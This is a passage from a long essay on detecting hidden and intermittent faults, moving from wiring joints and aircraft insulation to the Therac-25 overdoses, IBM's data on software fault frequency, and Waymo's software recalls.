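where *I* is the current and *R* the resistance. When a large heater draws 15 amps, the joint gives off 15² × 0.5, or about 112 watts. That is a little more than an old 100-watt light bulb, inside a plastic box in the wall. When a lamp draws 1 amp, the joint gives off half a watt, and when the circuit is off it gives off nothing.

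The defect is physical and always present, like corrosion on a boiler plate, but an inspector who opens the box in an empty house will find it cold. The fuse or circuit breaker doesn't cut the power, because the current is 15 amps, which the circuit is meant to carry. The heater still works, on about 112 volts instead of 120.

Measuring resistance from one end of the circuit to the other may not reveal the bad joint. A 100-foot run of the copper wire normally used for a 15-amp circuit has a resistance of about half an ohm, there and back, the same as the joint. The wire gives off as much heat as the joint but spreads it over 200 feet. A careful electrician who knew the length of the cable would notice that the joint had doubled the circuit's resistance, but if the length is unknown, the extra half ohm is easy to overlook. The contact may also happen to be good on the day of the test.

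Measuring resistance at several currents is better. Furse and Haupt describe a method that passes a series of currents through a cable, at 28 volts or less, and calculates the resistance at each one. In a healthy cable the resistance stays the same. Technicians have used changes in resistance to find bad crimps and poorly soldered joints without knowing beforehand what the resistance should be. But they must disconnect the cable first, and disturbing old connections can create new faults.

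The most direct check is to load the circuit and look for heat. A test at 3 amps is almost useless for this, because it produces only 4.5 watts at the joint, a twenty-fifth of the heat at full load. Cramer, Madaras and colleagues describe a more elaborate version for insulation in *Wire Inspection Technologies Under Development at NASA Langley Research Center*. They passed an alternating current of 5 amps through a wire, which warmed and cooled it in a regular cycle, and filmed it with an infrared camera. The images showed where the insulation had worn thin.

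### Arcs that come and go

An arc is a current that jumps through air between two conductors, or between a wire and nearby metal. It can begin where vibration has rubbed through the insulation, and it stops when the wires move apart again. Aircraft engineers call these "ticking" faults, according to Furse and Haupt. They tend to occur in flight, when the aircraft shakes and its temperature and humidity change, so a mechanic in a hangar often cannot reproduce them. They are elusive faults in the 2004 taxonomy, but their physical cause is plainer than most.

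Small arcs in wiring can turn into large ones. Aircraft makers of the 1970s liked polyimide, a tough plastic film best known as Kapton, because a very thin layer insulated well. Moisture breaks down its long molecules, and the film becomes brittle and cracks. Tiny arcs then run along the wet cracks, too weak to trip a circuit breaker or even disturb the signal in the wire. Each one turns a little of the plastic to carbon, which conducts electricity. When enough carbon has built up, an arc can flash over and spray molten metal.

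Ordinary circuit breakers protect poorly against arcing, and fires have started on circuits whose breakers never tripped. These breakers open the circuit when the current heats a strip made of two metals enough to bend it. According to Furse and Haupt, this takes about ten times the normal rated current for 0.35 to 0.8 seconds. A single arc may last only 1.25 milliseconds, and a burst of arcs 20 to 30 milliseconds.

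### How much looking misses

In 1996 TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded off New York, killing 230 people. Investigators concluded that fuel vapour in a tank had ignited, most likely because a wiring failure let a spark in. In 1998 a fire brought down Swissair Flight 111 off Nova Scotia, killing 229, and some of its entertainment-system wiring showed signs of arcing. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Enhanced Airworthiness Program for Airplane Systems/Fuel Tank Safety* (2007), the US rule on aircraft wiring that followed, cites both accidents.

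The accidents prompted a large comparison of visual inspection with laboratory tests, something boiler inspectors never managed for lap joints. A committee of government and industry experts organised it, and its chairman, Kent Hollinger, described the first stage at a hearing recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Aircraft Electrical System Safety* (2000). Teams inspected the wiring of 81 working airliners, all more than 20 years old, without taking anything apart. They recorded 3,215 defects. They judged that none called for immediate action across the fleet and that 182 deserved further study, though Aviation Today's *Product Focus Wire and Cable* (2003) counts 144 potentially hazardous items.

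In the second stage, the investigators removed wires from six recently retired airliners for laboratory analysis. Engineers also tested about 14 bundles on each aircraft with Lectromec's water method. Aviation Today reports between 0.44 and 4.17 insulation breaches per 1,000 feet of wire. Mark Brown, who worked for a wire-inspection company, scaled that up to the 150 miles of wire in a typical large airliner and estimated between 350 and more than 3,000 breaches per aircraft. His estimate assumes that the tested bundles were typical of the rest, which nobody could check without testing all the wire.

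Most breaches in the insulation do no harm, because exposed copper needs something to arc to. But each is a dormant fault, and the inspection reports had given no indication of how many there were.

Estimates of what the eye can find vary a great deal:

| Source of the estimate | What people were looking for | Share found by eye |
|---|---|---|
| Space Shuttle review team, as Cramer and colleagues report it | Wiring defects, in ideal conditions | Possibly below 70% |
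| Aviation Today | Breaches in aircraft insulation | A third or less |
| Traskos, of Lectromec | Breaches in one aircraft bundle | 2 out of 60 |

The Shuttle estimate followed a 1999 launch in which a chafed wire arced about five seconds after liftoff and shut down one of the two controllers on each of two main engines. The backup controllers took over. The review team's 70% figure is an informed guess, because the team was recommending that someone measure the success rate of visual inspection.

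The lowest figure for visual inspection comes from Traskos. His *Results of intrusive inspection on aircraft wire systems* reports that a trained team found two breaches in a bundle where his firm's instrument then found 60. Lectromec's other account of the study gives about 60 breaches across all six aircraft, so the 60 probably covers the whole project. It is unclear whether the two breaches do as well. The firm also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it sells the alternative to visual inspection. Aviation Today's "third or less" is a safer summary. Even if inspectors had found a third of the breaches, by Brown's scaling they would have missed more than 200 on the best of the six aircraft and about 2,200 on the worst. For comparison, the hammer test found at most 42% of broken staybolts.

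Inspectors miss defects mostly for mundane reasons. A crack may be smaller than a pinhead. A bundle may hold 75 wires or more, and an inspector can see only the outer ones. Clamps hide the places where wires rub, and some bundles run inside the aircraft's walls. Opening a bundle to look further can do damage, since old wire is stiff and cracks when bent. The Federal Aviation Administration warns for this reason against disturbing wires too often. Every close inspection of old wire shortens its life, whereas a boiler inspector can re-examine a plate without damaging it.

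Visual inspection was still useful because the water test finds bare copper but does not detect metal shavings on a wire bundle or lint piled beside it. On the large airliners, Aviation Today lists 143 findings of wires too close to the aircraft's structure and 134 of badly fitted or missing clamps, compared with 63 of cracked or worn insulation, the largest category of wire damage. These installation faults cause insulation breaches over the next decade, and a person with a torch can find and correct them. The committee chairman's list of bad habits included mechanics using wire bundles as ladder rungs.

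The 2007 rule requires aircraft makers to work out which zones of an aircraft contain wiring and are likely to collect dirt, and to write inspection and cleaning tasks for them. Airlines must add those tasks to their maintenance programmes. Before the rule, regulators examined aircraft systems closely but assumed that the wires between them needed only standard workmanship.

### Breakers that recognise an arc

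If inspectors miss a crack, an arc-fault circuit interrupter, usually a circuit breaker, is designed to cut the power as soon as the crack starts to arc. Its electronics measure the current at intervals of less than a millisecond, filter the measurements and compare the result with patterns typical of arcs.

House current reverses direction, so it passes through zero 120 times a second in the United States. At each zero the arc goes out, and it starts again only once the voltage has risen far enough to jump the gap. This leaves flat spots in the current that a heater or lamp does not produce. The arc also adds erratic high-frequency noise. A motor also causes a brief surge when it switches on, so an arc-fault breaker adds up the evidence over time before it trips. Requiring more evidence gives a fire more time to start, but if designers require too little, a vacuum cleaner may trip the breaker,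 and an annoyed owner may replace it with an ordinary one.

The 1999 edition of the National Electrical Code required arc-fault circuit interrupters on bedroom circuits in new houses from January 2002. The 2008 edition extended the requirement to most living areas, and the 2014 edition to kitchens and laundry rooms. Richard Healing, the US Navy's director of safety and survivability, told a House hearing in October 2000 that two manufacturers had demonstrated prototypes of aircraft versions the week before.

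There is little evidence of how much arc-fault breakers reduce house fires. The rule puts them mainly in new houses, where the insulation is least likely to have cracked, so comparing houses with and without them would mostly compare new wiring with old. The fires they prevent also can't be counted directly. The case for them rests mainly on laboratory tests and on the fact that an arc can start a fire before an ordinary breaker trips. These are good reasons to think they prevent some fires, but they aren't enough to estimate how many.

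Arc-fault breakers also do nothing about the 112-watt joint. As long as the loose terminal stays in contact, its current looks like that of any heater, so the breaker has no arcing pattern to detect. The breaker trips only if the contact deteriorates enough to spark. Like an interlock on a software-run machine, it protects only against the kinds of failure its designers anticipated.

### When a sample can speak for the rest

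Laboratories approve arc-fault breakers by testing samples. Results from a few units apply to the millions sold only if those units match the samples in materials, dimensions and assembly. If a manufacturer switches to a cheaper plastic after the test, the laboratory has tested a version that is no longer on sale.

UL therefore built its system around keeping units of the same product alike. From 1906 it sold labels for individual products, and manufacturers could use them only under supervision. The laboratory first tested samples under harsh conditions until it found their breaking point. About half the products failed. An inspector then checked the first factory batch against a handbook written for that product, and kept visiting the factory afterward. UL also repeated the laboratory tests at least once a year. By the early 1920s its inspectors were visiting thousands of factories from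 offices in 68 cities.

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues that UL earned its authority while it answered to fire insurers, who bore the cost of its mistakes. Manufacturers have paid for UL's testing since 1917, whether their products pass or fail, which seems to give UL a reason to go easy on them. Weil thinks the arrangement still works because buyers are usually the people a faulty product would hurt, so they want a label they can trust.

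A type test also covers only the dangers it was designed to check. Asbestos passed fire tests, and the work of UL and other fire experts helped make it popular in houses and schools, but the tests did not measure what its dust does to lungs.

Units that are identical when they leave the factory do not stay identical. Two of the six retired airliners were DC-9s, but one had 3.5 breaches per 1,000 feet of wire and the other had one per 2,000 feet. Aviation Today attributes this sevenfold difference to their surroundings and maintenance. The same wire can also age differently within one aircraft. On the Navy's P-3C patrol planes, failures of polyimide wire after five years ranged from none in the bomb bay to 91% along the middle of the wing's trailing edge, according to IEEE Spectrum. These failures could have occurred even if a laboratory had correctly approved the wire when it was new.

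People also modify the units. A week before the House hearing, a Continental Airlines jet made an emergency landing with a fire in the cockpit. A screw in a bulkhead had pierced a bundle of wires. The subcommittee's chairman, Tillie Fowler, pointed out that the screw was there to hold the aircraft's airworthiness certificate.

When units do stay alike, they share defects. Between October 2005 and March 2006, six fires broke out on regional jets of one model, and a seventh had occurred earlier. All seven began in the same component, an electrical switch under the floor beneath the captain's seat, where moisture had short-circuited the terminals. Inspecting another aircraft of that model would have shown much more about every other aircraft with the same switch in the same place than about how well its own airline maintained it. The Federal Aviation Administration ordered corrections for the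 whole model.

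## The Therac-25: a machine that passed inspection between two fatal overdoses

Two jets with the same switch can age differently, but two machines running the same program share every flaw in it from the first day. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a company owned by the Canadian government, installed eleven Therac-25 radiation therapy machines in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, these machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

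The Therac-25 fired a beam of electrons. It treated shallow tumours with the electrons directly, using magnets to spread the beam to a safe concentration. For deeper tumours, it put a target in the beam to turn the electrons into X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter to even them out. The filter absorbed so much radiation that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times stronger than electron treatment. A turntable held the equipment for both modes and rotated the right set into place. The great danger in such a machine is an X-ray-strength beam with the turntable in the wrong position, because then nothing absorbs the beam before it reaches the patient.

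### Two overdoses in three weeks

The East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had used its Therac-25 for two years and treated more than 500 patients. On 21 March 1986 a man came in for his ninth treatment after surgery for a tumour on his back. He was due to receive an electron dose of 180 rads, a unit of absorbed radiation. The operator, who had become a fast typist over the years, entered "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, a common slip because most patients received X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return several times to keep the other entries. The screen showed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

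The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine explained this only as a "dose input 2" error. According to the display, the patient had received 6 of the 202 units requested, and the machine had only paused, so the operator could resume by pressing one key. Pauses were routine, and a therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose malfunctions on some days. So the operator pressed the key, and the machine stopped again with the same message.

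After the first dose, the patient felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. He was getting up to find help when the second one hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator did not know anything was wrong until the patient pounded on the door. Later simulations suggested he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads in less than a second, over an area of about a centimetre. He died five months later.

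Nobody at the hospital suspected an overdose that day. A doctor thought the man had received an electric shock, the hospital physicist, Fritz Hager, found the machine's calibration within specification, and the clinic went on treating patients with it until evening. The next day the clinic shut the machine down, and two AECL engineers spent a day testing it but could not reproduce Malfunction 54. The one from head office reportedly said that a Therac-25 could not overdose a patient. AECL's engineers then suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found no grounding problem and no sign that the machine could shock anyone. Hager checked the calibration again and found it satisfactory. On 7 April the clinic put the machine back into service.

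As far as anyone can tell, these findings were all correct. The machine was well calibrated and electrically sound, and it did not malfunction during the engineers' tests. On 11 April, its fifth day back in use, the same operator treated a man with skin cancer on his face. She made the same slip, corrected it the same way and saw Malfunction 54 again. The intercom was working this time, and she heard him moaning for help. He died on 1 May of radiation injury to the brain.

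### How Hager reproduced the failure

Hager took the machine out of service and began his own investigation. The operator remembered exactly which keys she had pressed, and after much effort the two of them reproduced Malfunction 54 by repeating the sequence. The failure depended on how quickly the operator edited the prescription, so Hager had to practice before he could type fast enough to cause it at will.

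Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54* reproduces his written procedure, which is almost an ordinary treatment. The user sets the machine up for electrons, types X for the mode, accepts the default energy, and enters a dose of 200 and a time of 0.8 minutes. The user presses return rapidly to reach the bottom of the screen, goes straight back up, changes X to E and the energy from 25 to 10, and returns to the bottom. When "beam ready" appears, the user turns the beam on. The statement ends, "You have just delivered a dose of approximately 25,000 rads".

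Hager first measured a dose of about 804 rads, but his instrument had saturated, meaning the radiation was beyond what it could register. After adjusting it, he could tell only that the dose was above 4,000 rads. The Therac-25's own detectors could saturate too, which probably explains why the screen had shown an underdose when the patient had just received a hundred times his prescribed dose.

The next day an AECL engineer called to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager told him to type faster. AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

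When a boiler explodes, investigators can examine the fragments. An overdose left the Therac-25 physically unchanged, and the best record of what had triggered it was the operator's memory. The only form of inspection that worked was to reproduce the failure, which let Hager and AECL measure the dose, repeat the failure on another machine and look for its cause in the program. AECL's earlier day of unsuccessful tests showed only that two engineers had not triggered the failure with their own way of typing. More days of the same tests would have added little, just as a fourth inspector with a hammer would have missed the same partly broken staybolts. Once somebody knew the timing, the fault that had looked elusive was a solid one, in the terms of the 2004 taxonomy.

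### What happened in eight seconds

The program ran several tasks in rapid alternation, starting a new round every tenth of a second. One task read the keyboard, another prepared the beam and a third moved the turntable. They passed information to each other through shared locations in the computer's memory. Leveson and Turner reconstruct the failure from AECL's description to the regulator, which they say leaves some questions unanswered. In simplified form, it ran like this:

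1. The operator typed "x". The keyboard task stored the mode and energy as a two-part code, with one part for the beam and the other for the turntable.
2. The beam task read its part, looked up the settings for X-rays and began to set the magnets that bend the beam. There were several magnets, each with its own delay, and setting them all took about 8 seconds.
3. The operator reached the bottom of the screen, and the keyboard task recorded that data entry was complete.
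4. She moved back up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom. The keyboard task updated both parts of the code.
5. While waiting for the magnets, the beam task was supposed to check for such edits, but it did so only while a marker in memory was on. The program switched the marker off after the first magnet's delay, when it should have waited until the last magnet was set. The later edit therefore had no effect on the beam.
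6. The turntable task read its own part of the code, which now specified electrons, and moved the turntable to the electron position.
7. When the magnets were ready, the record still showed that data entry was complete. The beam task moved on to the next phase and did not read the code again.

The screen and the turntable were now set for electrons, but the beam was set for X-rays. The program apparently did not check that the beam and turntable settings matched.

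The trigger thus depended on both what the operator typed and when she made the correction. An edit during the first magnet's delay would have worked properly. A slow edit, still under way when the last magnet was set, would apparently also have worked, because the beam task could then detect it and start again. An operator could mismatch the beam and turntable only by going to the bottom of the screen, back up and down again within about 8 seconds.

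Engineers checking a machine have little reason to type the wrong mode, and even less to correct it in a hurry. Making and quickly correcting that mistake came naturally to someone who had entered prescriptions for years and had often made the same slip. Before the first machine was installed, operators complained that entering treatments took too long, so AECL changed the program to let them copy existing values by pressing return. Retyping every value would probably have taken the operator at Tyler more than 8 seconds.

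### The same fault in the Therac-20

AECL had developed an earlier machine, the Therac-20, with the French company CGR. The Therac-20 also treated patients with both electrons and X-rays, and AECL had reused some of its program in the Therac-25. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, tried to reproduce the failure on his Therac-20 and couldn't.

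Two months later, Borger traced blown fuses on the centre's Therac-20 to the same bug. The centre used the machine to teach students, and ever since acquiring it, fuses had blown and breakers had tripped whenever a new class began, sometimes three times a week at first and then not at all for months. Borger realised that beginners make many kinds of mistakes and correct them in inventive ways. By experimenting, he found that certain editing sequences coincided with the blown fuses.

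No patient had been hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate electrical circuits that monitored the beam and mechanical interlocks that did not depend on the program. When the settings disagreed, the circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The Therac-25's designers had decided not to duplicate all of these devices and relied on the program instead. The Therac-20's software was like the fragile glass in the philosophers' puzzle, which thick packing keeps from breaking. AECL reused some of that software in the Therac-25 without the same protection.

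The interlocks had also helped to hide the fault. Technicians saw a blown fuse as a nuisance, and for years nobody in Chicago had reason to connect it with the software. AECL's engineers could reasonably have felt confident in code that had treated patients for years without injuring any, but that safety record depended on the circuits as well as the code. The circuits are hard to fault for this, since without them the bug would have been discovered by killing someone. The lesson is to investigate each time an interlock acts, since that may be the only sign of an underlying fault.

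### A safety gain of five orders of magnitude

AECL had already repaired the Therac-25 after an earlier accident. In July 1985, at a clinic in Hamilton, Ontario, the machine shut down five seconds into a treatment and displayed "no dose". The operator kept pressing the key to proceed until the machine had stopped five times. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads.

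AECL could not reproduce that failure either. Its engineers suspected one of the three switches that reported the turntable's position. They deliberately introduced the error they assumed had occurred and found that a single wrong signal could make the position ambiguous. They changed the design so that the computer could work out the position even if any one switch failed. AECL said the change had improved safety "by at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times, but admitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be sure what had caused the accident. Leveson and Turner think the cause was probably a software error.

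The figure may have been a fair estimate for the switches, but hospitals took it to apply to the whole machine. AECL finished modifying the Therac-25 in Yakima, Washington, on 6 September 1985. That December, a woman treated there developed a striped burn on her hip. The staff considered several explanations and X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. AECL sent them two pages of reasons why its machine could not have caused the burn. The staff recorded the cause as unknown, and the physicist later wrote that after such an improvement in safety they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault.

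No one could have confirmed the claimed 100,000-fold improvement by using the machine. If the machine had failed once in 10,000 treatments before the repair, it would have to fail only once in a billion afterward. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion treatments without a failure. AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if those hours had been free of failures and typical of later use, they would show only that the machine failed less often than about once in 900 hours.

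AECL left software errors out of its formal safety analysis of March 1983. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and noted that a program does not deteriorate through wear or fatigue. Software does lack the deterioration that a boiler inspector mainly looks for, but a program can contain errors from the start. AECL did not justify its estimate that the computer had a 4 in a billion probability of selecting the wrong mode.

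*The Therac-25* (Leveson, 2017) reports that in every software-related accident Leveson had investigated or read about in 30 years, someone had used a probabilistic risk assessment to convince decision makers that the accident could not happen. Her sample consists only of accidents, so it cannot show how often such assessments are right. She prefers the approach of SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify and does not allow predicted probabilities. The Navy had lost about one submarine every three years before the programme, and in the 54 years since, it had lost none that the programme covered. But SUBSAFE mainly protects submarines from flooding, which depends on welds, pipes and valves, and inspectors can verify a weld more fully than software.

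### Would reading the code have found it?

The fault was visible in the code. Leveson and Turner's simplified version of the relevant routines is only a few dozen lines long, and a reader who knows that the marker matters can find the mistake quickly. AECL repaired part of the fault by having the program switch off the marker after the last magnet instead of the first, and the rest by adding a variable that recorded whether the cursor had left the bottom of the screen.

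A reviewer in 1983 would not have known that. One person had written the program over several years in assembly language, a notation close to the computer's own instructions, and left very little documentation. Each routine was sensible by itself. The failure depended on how a marker, a magnet's delay and the operator's typing speed interacted, and the typing speed was not in the code. AECL had found "cursor up" problems twice in 1985, in a mode that service technicians used, and thought it had fixed them both times. Nobody knows whether those problems were related to the one at Tyler.

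The FDA had required AECL only to show that the Therac-25 was substantially as safe and effective as a product already on the market, and this did not involve reviewing the machine's code.

However, a reviewer could have condemned the program without finding this bug. Its tasks shared memory without proper coordination, so one could act on information that another was about to change. Nothing checked that the beam matched the turntable's position. The machine also relied largely on software to keep it from killing patients. These three weaknesses are easier to see than a misplaced marker, and correcting the third would have protected patients from faults that nobody had found.

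This is roughly what Leveson and Turner argue. They think it is a mistake to focus on single bugs because "there will always be another bug", and the machine's later history supports them. Four days after the second Tyler accident, AECL sent clinics a letter telling them to remove the cap of the cursor-up key and tape over the switch underneath. The FDA objected that the letter did not mention the defect or the danger. In January 1987 a Therac-25 in Yakima overdosed another patient. The investigators attributed the accident to software, but again they could not reproduce the failure.

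The final repair plan had more than 20 changes. One was a circuit that stopped the beam independently of the software after a single abnormally strong pulse. The old design had waited for three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds, and by then the patients at Tyler had received their overdoses. The new circuit protected the patient whichever fault caused the pulse. Massachusetts had similarly acted against the lap joint itself in boilers because inspectors could not find the cracks.

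Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a system that does a complicated task entirely in hardware may be as hard to check as a program. The Therac-25's circuit works because it guards against a danger that is simple to state, too much radiation coming out of the machine. An interlock is much harder to design when nobody can reduce the harm to a quantity that a sensor can measure.

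Leveson wrote in 2017 that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software and assuming that reused code was safe because it had worked elsewhere. She added that almost all software-related accidents come from flawed requirements, not coding mistakes. In 1993, she and Turner had called the Therac-25 accidents fairly unusual because they did involve coding mistakes. But even code that matched its specification perfectly would not have protected patients if nobody had specified that the beam must not fire when the turntable is in the wrong place.

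### Faults that appear once in 5,000 years

Edward Adams of IBM measured how rarely software faults can cause failures. In 1984 he published an analysis of design errors that customers had reported in the company's software. *Taking Software Seriously* (Ladkin, 2005) says the reports ran from 1975 to 1980. Such data are scarce because most collections of faults don't record how much people used the program. *What do we know about software reliability?* (Jones, 2020) explains that IBM had those figures because it charged customers by machine usage.

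Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control*, summarise Adams's results for nine major products. They group the faults by how long a single user would wait, on average, to see each one cause a failure:

| Average wait, in years of use | Share of faults | Share of the failures a typical user sees |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 | 28.2% | 2.1% |
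| 500 | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 | 0.4% | 30.0% |

The last column gives each group's share of failures, which is its relative failure rate (its share of faults divided by its waiting time) divided by the total for all groups. The third of the faults that cause failures least often account for less than 1% of failures, and the 1.4% that cause them most often account for more than half. The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products, and the rarest group always made up between 31% and 35% of the faults.

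IBM could observe faults this rare only because it had so many customers. If 10,000 customers each use a program for a year, a fault that causes a failure once every 5,000 years on average will appear about twice. One tester with one computer has practically no chance of seeing it. According to Ladkin, the best statistical testing can find only faults that cause a failure at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. On Adams's figures, testing to that limit would find roughly 1 or 2% of the faults, which cause a little over half of the failures.

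Testing a program under greater stress doesn't get round this limit. Littlewood and Strigini note that software fails because of particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than excessive load. Software therefore has no equivalent of the boiler's water test. They also describe diminishing returns from testing, using data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and their repairs, the average time between failures was 289 units of running time, and testing had taken 22 times that long. After 130 failures, the average was 1,054 units, and testing had taken 70 times that long.

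Cobb and Mills conclude that testers should imitate real use instead of trying to exercise every path through a program. They estimate that imitating real use is 21 times as efficient at raising the average time between failures. Adams thought that once a program had been in use for some hundreds of months, the typical customer should usually wait for a defect to cause trouble before fixing it. Repairs can introduce new defects, and Cobb and Mills report that most of the failures he traced came from an attempt to repair an earlier one. This advice is sensible for business software, where a failure usually wastes someone's afternoon. But both recommendations give every failure equal weight, and a fault that kills one patient in a thousand years of use is worth finding.

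The Tyler fault caused two accidents in about two years at one clinic. By Adams's standard, that would put it near the bottom row of the table, among the most frequent 0.4% of faults. Yet it went undiagnosed through thousands of hours of use and a day of deliberate searching by the manufacturer.

The fault's frequency also depended on who was operating the machine. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability is always specific to a setting, and that nobody knows how to convert a reliability figure from one setting to another. At Tyler the fault became more likely to appear as the operator's typing improved. In Chicago it appeared when the students were new and stopped appearing once they had learned to use the machine.

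## Driverless cars: recalls for behaviour instead of parts

Software that drives a car on public roads encounters a new situation on almost every trip. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. An automated driving system of sensors, computers and software steers and brakes the cars. Between February 2024 and November 2026, the company recalled its cars eight times, each time for how they behaved in a particular situation, not for a broken part.

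### What the law counts as a defect

No US regulator approves a new car model before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, so the main check comes while the cars are in service. If a safety defect is discovered later, the manufacturer must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it, which is called a recall.

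Title 49, section 30102 of the US Code covers "any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material" of a vehicle or its equipment. A boiler inspector would have recognised the last three, which concern what a thing is made of and how it was put together, but performance is what the vehicle does.

Courts have had to decide what counts as a defect, because the section doesn't specify it. In a 1975 case about truck wheels that kept breaking, a federal appeals court ruled that NHTSA could establish a defect from a significant number of failures in use, without identifying what was wrong with the metal. In the terms of the 2004 taxonomy, NHTSA can act on the failures and leave the manufacturer to look for the fault.

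Recalls based on behaviour suit driving software well. Waymo lists the driving system as the defective equipment and identifies it by software release. In its first recall filing, it gave the part number as not applicable, said 100% of units had the defect, and left the cause blank.

### A pickup towed backwards

That filing was Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), on the form that manufacturers use to report defects. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was pulling a pickup backwards. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the lane on its right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speeds, and nobody was hurt.

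A driving system has to predict where the vehicles around it will go next. An ordinary trailer is easy to predict because its wheels point straight ahead and it follows whatever is pulling it. A pickup towed backwards has its steerable front wheels at the rear. In the Waymo case those wheels were turned, so the pickup stayed out to one side, and Waymo's software predicted its path wrongly. The company did not state the predicted path, but the software probably had the pickup falling in behind the tow truck.

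The second collision helped to show that the fault was input-triggered. Two human drivers will often deal with an odd obstacle differently, but Waymo's two cars made the same mistake. The second car did so within minutes of the first, whereas the Therac-25's engineers had spent a day trying to reproduce a failure.

Waymo discussed the collisions with NHTSA on 15 December. It began installing new software on 20 December, nine days after the collisions, and had updated all 444 affected cars by 12 January. After four more discussions with the regulator, Waymo's Safety Board decided on 7 February to report a defect. The company filed the recall form on 16 February, five weeks after the updates were finished. Waymo owned every car, so it had no other owners to notify.

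The recall therefore made no repairs beyond those Waymo had already made. It was useful because it put the trigger and the remedy on a public record, which the regulator can compare with later incidents.

### What a garage inspection would have shown

A mechanic who examined the two cars on the morning of 11 December would probably have found the brakes, tyres and steering in order, and the cameras clean and correctly aimed. The mechanic could honestly have passed both cars. An inspection that afternoon would have found nothing new except damage to the front of each car.

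Waymo later recalled cars that had driven past stopped school buses. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the company wrote that the sensors "remained fully functional" as the cars went by. Waymo meant this as reassurance that the cars could still detect and avoid a child, but the statement also implies that an inspection of the sensors would have found no fault.

A mechanic could have read one relevant fact off the car, its software version. Waymo used the version to work out which cars to recall, but it was useful only after the collisions, when the company knew which versions were faulty. Somewhat similarly, an inspector could use the type of joint on a finished boiler as a sign of hidden cracks only once boilermakers had learned to connect the two.

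A response test would have revealed the fault if someone had thought to include a truck driving straight ahead in a turning lane while towing a backwards-facing pickup whose wheels were turned.

### Eight recalls

The Next Web's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones* counts the June 2026 recall as the sixth, which makes the two November recalls the seventh and eighth.

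| Recall | Triggering situation | How it came to light | Cars | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Pickup towed backwards at an angle | Two collisions | 444 | New software |
| June 2024 | Poles and similar objects | Waymo found it, with a federal investigation already open | 672 | New software and map |
| May 2025 | Gates and chains | Low-speed collisions | 1,212 | New software |
| December 2025 | Stopped school buses | A news report, then a school district's records | 3,067 | New software |
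| May 2026 | Flooded road | An empty car met one | 3,791 | Interim limits on driving |
| June 2026 | Freeway construction zones | 13 cars entered them | 3,871 | New software and operating changes |
| November 2026 | Closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents | 4,488 | None yet; cars kept off freeways |
| November 2026 | Officer directing traffic by hand | A collision | 4,488 | New software |

The second recall shows how broadly "performance" can be interpreted. WardsAuto reports that the cars could fail to avoid poles, and Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists an out-of-date map as part of the defective equipment. In the third recall, as in the first, the update came before the recall report, but the delay was longer. According to InsideEVs, Waymo had finished the update for gates and chains by late December 2024, but its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) is dated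 12 May.

Outsiders brought the school-bus problem to the regulator's attention. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* traces the investigation to a media report about a car in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 that did not stay stopped for a bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The school district in Austin, Texas, then sent NHTSA a record of 19 incidents.

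Waymo said the affected software began with its release of 20 August 2025, which suggests that an update introduced the fault. Edward Adams had also found at IBM that repairs often caused new failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that the company had corrected every car by 17 November. But Austin officials counted at least five more illegal passes after the update, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

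A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo installed it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

Waymo had no finished remedy when it reported its recall over flooded roads. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* describes an empty car that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026. Waymo changed its operations that day. In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA said the defect was that a car might slow down and then drive into the water anyway. The regulator treated Waymo's changes as interim and required an amended report.

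The trigger for the last recall in the table unfolded over time, as at Tyler. A car was following a police officer's directions at a junction when something briefly blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo finished the update on 6 November, before filing the recall.

### Closed freeway lanes

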